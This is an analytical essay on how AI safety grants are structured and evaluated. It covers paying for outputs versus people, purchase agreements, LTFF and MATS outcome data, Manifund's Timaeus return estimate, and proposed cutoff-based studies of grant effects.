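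Paying for deliverables also rewards work that is easy to show. Habryka regretted that Turner's research on power-seeking had been presented in a formal, academic way, which led people to overestimate the strength of its results. He had often seen the same problem in work that aimed partly to make the field look legitimate. A researcher who needs to impress a funder has a similar reason to choose a respectable format over a clearer one.

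A funder can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Caleb Parikh raised this problem about a $72,827 workshop run by Conjecture, an AI safety company. He argued that organisations present their most appealing projects to funders and can then spend the money they save on something less valuable. Partly for this reason, he treated the grant as only about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been. This is less of a problem with individuals who have no other income, because they have less money to move around.

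A research output may meet its specification and still be harmful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a Manifund regrantor, gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark, a test of what AI systems can do. Richardson worried that such tests could help companies make their models more capable, and the confidential proposal contained too little information to settle the question.

### "People, not projects"

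Startup investors often say that the founders matter more than the idea. Manifund similarly advises its regrantors to "fund people, not projects". Joel Becker began regranting with a similar preference. He had a large professional network but no serious expertise in any one area, and thought he would be better at choosing people than at comparing research agendas.

Becker later decided he had been "pretty wrong" about this advantage. Only one of his eight grants came from asking his network for recommendations, and only one came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected he had spent too little time talking to people in person, and that $50,000 was too small a budget for the ambitious ideas his contacts might suggest. He felt that after the first $10,000 or so, a donor who trusted him was betting on his taste rather than on information others lacked.

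He still believed that a wide network could be an advantage, so this doesn't rule out backing people, but it does show how much that approach depends on what a particular funder knows. A regrantor who has never worked with an applicant needs either an output to look at or someone else's judgement. Becker relied heavily on other people's judgement for his later $150,000 grant to the safety group Lyptus Research. He wrote on Manifund that his view of the team was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

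### Paying on results

Funders could also promise to pay for concrete outcomes once they exist, instead of giving money unconditionally. Manifund has invited donors to offer purchase agreements or advance market commitments for specific AI safety work. Under a purchase agreement, a buyer agrees a price with a particular supplier. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets certain conditions, which gives suppliers a reason to develop it.

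Manifund's example is a $10,000 deal for three long magazine essays on subjects such as disagreements at AI companies over regulation. The New Critic's *Sponsor longform reporting projects by extraordinary gen z writers* describes the money as half of a $20,000 grant, with the other half for general operations. The magazine had previously been able to send writers on assignment only if they paid their own travel costs, so it would have struggled to wait for payment until the essays were finished. The published terms do not require it to wait. The agreement specifies an output but still looks much like an ordinary grant.

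If payment depended on delivery, the researcher would bear the risk of failure. Suppose a project costs a researcher $50,000 in living expenses and has an even chance of success. A grant costs the funder $50,000 whether or not the project works. A buyer who pays only for success would have to offer $100,000 for the researcher to break even on average, and probably more to make up for the risk of earning nothing. The buyer would save nothing on average, and people without savings could not afford to take part.

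Leech's first review is an example of that risk. He and his collaborator wrote the 2023 edition without a buyer committed to paying for it. People valued the review, but when the two sought retroactive funding, they got none.

Investors could instead carry the risk through an impact market, where they pay for a project at the start and share the reward if a later funder buys its results. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried buying results years ago, when they paid Ben Kuhn for half the "impact" of an existing literature review. Manifund set out to make impact markets work, but *What happened to impact markets* acknowledges that its small trials were not worth the complication, because good investors are scarce and coordination is expensive. Manifund now suggests that founders set up ordinary companies, so that investors can buy shares and large funders can offer prizes or purchase commitments.

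Paying for results might suit a team building a tool, but it would do little for someone who wants to spend six months studying. A funder would have to decide which result to pay for. A job offer is the obvious choice, but it depends on employers as well as on the trainee, and the people who most need a stipend are the least able to wait for the money.

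## How upskilling grants are evaluated and what they have led to

Most evaluations of training count how many people later get a job in AI safety. But a new job only adds to the field if the person would otherwise have got there later or not at all, and if the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that if either condition fails, a programme has merely moved someone around. Trainees can guess at the first condition, but only employers know much about the second, and evaluators have rarely asked them.

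Timing is another problem. A person who studies for six months may then join a fellowship, apply for research funding and look for a job, so an evaluation after one year could easily come partway through these steps. After five years, however, so much else has happened that it is hard to say what the stipend contributed.

Successes are also easier to find than failures. People whose careers went well have job titles and papers, and more reason to write about the grant. Most of the LTFF's anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less, a range that includes many grants to beginners. One manager sympathised with people early in their careers who did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to a movement they might leave. That is a good reason for privacy, but anonymity prevents outsiders from following up many of the people whose results would be most informative.

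### Comparing a grant with the alternatives

LTFF managers rarely calculated the value of a single application. One guessed in 2023 that they did so explicitly for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. A common shortcut was to do a rough calculation for a class of grants, such as independent research, and then apply rules of thumb. Another was to compare an application with an imagined break-even grant, one only just worth making. If the application cost five times as much, the manager would ask whether five break-even grants would do more good.

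An invented example shows what such a comparison requires when the application is for training. One simple measure is the number of research months a grant adds:

research months gained = (rise in the chance of entering the field × months then worked) + (chance of entering anyway × months saved)

Suppose a $50,000 grant pays for someone to upskill. Without it, they have a 40 per cent chance of entering the field, where they would work for 36 months. If they would have entered anyway, the grant brings them in three months sooner. If the grant raises their chance of entering by 15 percentage points, it adds 0.15 × 36 = 5.4 months of work from the higher chance and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 months from the earlier start, or 6.6 months in total. If it raises the chance by only 5 points, the total is 3.0 months.

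The same $50,000 could pay an established researcher for six months. The upskilling grant is therefore the better use of the money if it raises the recipient's chance of entering the field by more than about 13 percentage points. No funder appears to have published an estimate of how much its grants raise that chance.

The calculation also leaves out the quality of the research. If the trainee's months were worth half as much as the established researcher's, the 15-point rise would be worth only 3.3 of the researcher's months. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the researcher would have done nothing useful without the grant. If half the work would have happened anyway, the output grant adds only three months, and a 5-point rise is enough to match it. Short timelines favour the researcher, because with 12 months of useful work ahead instead of 36, the 15-point rise would add only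 3.0 months.

### Reviews of the LTFF's grants

In 2023 a reader asked the LTFF what fraction of its upskilling grantees were doing valuable work several years later. A manager replied that the fund had no public data but was carrying out retrospective evaluations, with a particular focus on upskilling grants. The fund wanted outside groups to do most of this work, to reduce bias. Its own quick checks suggested that the grants often sped up grantees' progress, and the manager hoped to share figures within a few months. No such evaluation appears to have come out before the fund closed three years later.

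An independent review does exist for some of the earliest grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, assessed 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after the fund made them:

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
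| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes had also done so, the total would be 17. Those six matter even more by value, since they received 36 per cent of the money. Sempere left out another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

The review was deliberately quick. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and did not contact most of them. He was at first inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some cases, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken one could hurt the person assessed.

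The review is weak evidence about training because Sempere did not separate upskilling grants from the rest. The two assessments he published concern AI safety videos and a community centre in Moscow. He noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. That favours output grants to people with a track record, though such people may also be easier to find online.

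### What training programmes report

Fellowships and courses train people similar to those who receive individual stipends, and they have published more about their results than the funders of those stipends have. But Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot advertised that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or give the number of graduates.

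MATS is among the more open of the 17. It surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. MATS (2026) gives no response rate and warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. In its table, 83 to 100 per cent of respondents in each cohort are at an AI safety organisation, but the text gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also lists at least half of every cohort at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap heavily or some figures are wrong. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact, which seems right.

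The publication figures are more useful because they show how long results can take. In the two most recent cohorts, 33 and 40 per cent of respondents had published something since the programme, compared with 64 to 100 per cent in earlier cohorts.

An older MATS survey, from 2024, had a response rate of 46 per cent. In it, 10 per cent of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said one to six months. Asked whether their publication would have happened without MATS, 78 per cent said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean almost anything.

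Thirty per cent also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have found their own way into the field, though they may still have needed the mentor MATS provided. The figure is more worrying for funders who pay only for stipends, because money was apparently not the obstacle for these people.

The most recent figures from ARENA cover a course held in London in May and June 2026. All 26 people who finished it answered the surveys, but there was no comparison group. Six had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, though all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through being in the London office. Most of the rest were applying or planned to.

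ARENA also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, while the course taught it in four, followed by a week of projects. This gives a direct but subjective estimate of about five and a half weeks saved. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, which an estimate of time saved doesn't measure.

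Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers faster, and that not every placement has to be one that wouldn't have happened otherwise. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the investigations. A funder may therefore know much more than the public, but outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

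### What some grantees went on to do

Jay Bailey has given one of the fullest accounts of an LTFF upskilling grant. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years and had almost no machine learning experience. The fund paid him 75 per cent of his salary as a contractor, plus money for tutoring and computing. He planned 25 hours of concentrated study a week and managed about 20. After five months he had a place at SERI MATS, in a group led by the researcher Owain Evans.

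Bailey was sure that he would have taken much longer to learn the material without the grant. He also found that he did not need a full course in linear algebra before programming neural networks, which a mentor could have told him at the start. His account supports the claim that funding helps people learn faster, but at the time he was moving from one form of training to another. He planned to ask for more funding if he could not find a job afterwards.

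Enough time has passed to assess the long-term results of two LTFF grants from 2019, to Orpheus Lummis and Joar Skalse. In 2023, a fund manager said the LTFF had been making upskilling grants for only a year or two. A reader pointed to the $10,000 that Lummis received in April 2019 to study before a PhD. The manager admitted the mistake and promised to tell the people working on the evaluations about such early grants. Lummis's grant falls within the period Sempere reviewed, but Sempere published no assessment of it. Skalse's grant was made a few months too late to be included in that review.

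A good career for either Lummis or Skalse would be weak evidence that the grant helped, because Lummis was already heading for a doctorate and Skalse for a career in AI safety. A list of their later jobs and papers can't show whether they did anything sooner or better because of the money.

Joseph Bloom's progress is easier to follow, and more than one funder could take credit for it. The LTFF gave him a $50,000 research grant. According to Manifund (2026), Bloom had been working independently for six months when he received a further $25,000 through its regranting programme in July 2023 for another six months of research. By Manifund's account, he used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability, and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining its open models. Since both grants paid for research, his career is better evidence that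 output grants can develop people than that upskilling grants do.

Sean Peters's case is the clearest link between a career transition grant and later work. In September 2025, Joel Becker gave him $32,000 through Manifund for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. Becker then gave another $41,000 for research on AI and hacking. Peters says on Lyptus Research's page that the two grants paid for his transition and led to the group's founding.

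The research grant produced a study of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by how long their tasks take human experts, and the study adapted this method. Ten security professionals took part to provide the human comparison. Peters also explored how models choose when to attack, but did not finish that work.

In April 2026 Becker recommended $150,000 for Lyptus Research in two grants. The second, of $50,000, used up the rest of his budget, and he told Lyptus that he had contacted other funders on its behalf. These grants show that Becker still believed in Peters after seeing his work. They are weaker evidence than a grant from a new funder would be, because Becker had also made all the earlier grants, although he did consult colleagues. It is also unclear how much of the result to credit to the $32,000, since the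 published study came from the research grant.

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's boldest claim about results concerns Timaeus, a research group. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 for its founders to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. This was an output grant, meant to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026.

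Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrants would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted in total.

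The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the calculation | Value of the 2023 regrants |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| Count only the part of Resolution's grant that is unconditional | $5.2 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 10 per cent instead of 20 | $3.8 million |
| Dilute the early stake by 20 per cent in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $3.9 million |

The second row reflects the terms of the grant. In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The last row corrects for the smaller part of the company that existing owners hold after a startup sells new shares, which Manifund's calculation ignores. The 20 per cent is only an illustration, but any realistic figure would lower the return.

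A more basic problem is that the $160 million is a cost. It will pay for research that Resolution mostly hasn't done yet, and a large budget does not show that the research will succeed. A startup's value at least depends on what investors expect to earn, whereas a charity's funding depends on what donors hope it will achieve. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the main donor, Coefficient Giving, describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, so Timaeus was not the only reason for the funding. Manifund accepts that Irving may deserve much of the credit.

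Manifund's own earlier review was more modest. In 2025 Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that the regrants had brought its start forward by several months. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, was "pretty sure" the public support had helped win over later funders. If Hoogland is right, the regrants may have mattered more than Richardson thought, but the later funding is weaker evidence that the regrantors chose well, because later funders were partly following them.

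Manifund also picked this example because it turned out well. That selection matters less than it might seem, because a few very large successes can justify a programme in which most grants achieve little. If the $7.6 million were a sound measure of extra impact, this one grant could justify the cost of all the others, but its result would still be a poor guide to what the next regrant will achieve. The more defensible case for the grant is that a team began promising research some months sooner and, in Richardson's view, showed that its approach was worth pursuing.

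### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

Rejected applicants could provide the comparison that all these cases lack. Selectors choose people who already look more likely to succeed, so comparing all funded applicants with all rejected ones would not isolate the grant's effect. A regression discontinuity design reduces this problem by comparing people who scored just above the cutoff with people who scored just below it. If the cutoff is 2.9, someone who scored 2.95 is probably much like someone who scored 2.85, but only the first gets the money. If the people just above the cutoff are clearly more likely to end up in AI safety, the grant is the most plausible reason.

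Researchers already study science funding in this way. Thomas-Walters cites 2018 work by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt on early-career grants as an example. For AI safety, she proposes checking whether each applicant was working full-time in the field eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. An evaluator could find much of this on public profiles without relying on applicants' opinions of their own progress. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

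The LTFF's records seem well suited to such a study, because managers gave applications numerical scores and took the most care with those near the threshold. The threshold also rose, so an applicant with a score of 2.3 could have received money in October 2022 but not in December. Comparing people with the same score before and after the change would be a useful second test, though other things changed that winter too. An evaluator would also have to check whether managers had raised the scores of applicants they favoured to get them over the threshold.

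Such a study would measure the effect of being approved for an LTFF grant, which is not quite the same as the effect of training, because some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere and trained anyway. This is a strength for a funder deciding where to give, because the study would show what the funder's own grant changed.

Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose again that 40 per cent of unfunded people enter the field. A simple comparison would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a rise to 45 per cent would take about 1,500 in each. A cutoff study usually needs more, since it relies mainly on people near the cutoff. The LTFF described only 25 grants as upskilling in the sixteen months to April 2023. Thomas-Walters recognises the problem and suggests pooling applicants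 from several programmes.

Kidd has resisted a different proposal, to choose some MATS fellows at random from the best applicants. He argues that mentors are volunteers who want to pick the people they work with, and that a weaker cohort would be too great a loss when human-level AI may be only a few years away. A cutoff study avoids these objections because it uses decisions selectors have already made.

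A cutoff study would provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, however. One person who has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said that a course of fifteen exists mainly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another reader, argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Whichever of them is right, a cutoff study would be much more useful for deciding whether to fund a few more people than for deciding whether to fund anyone at all.
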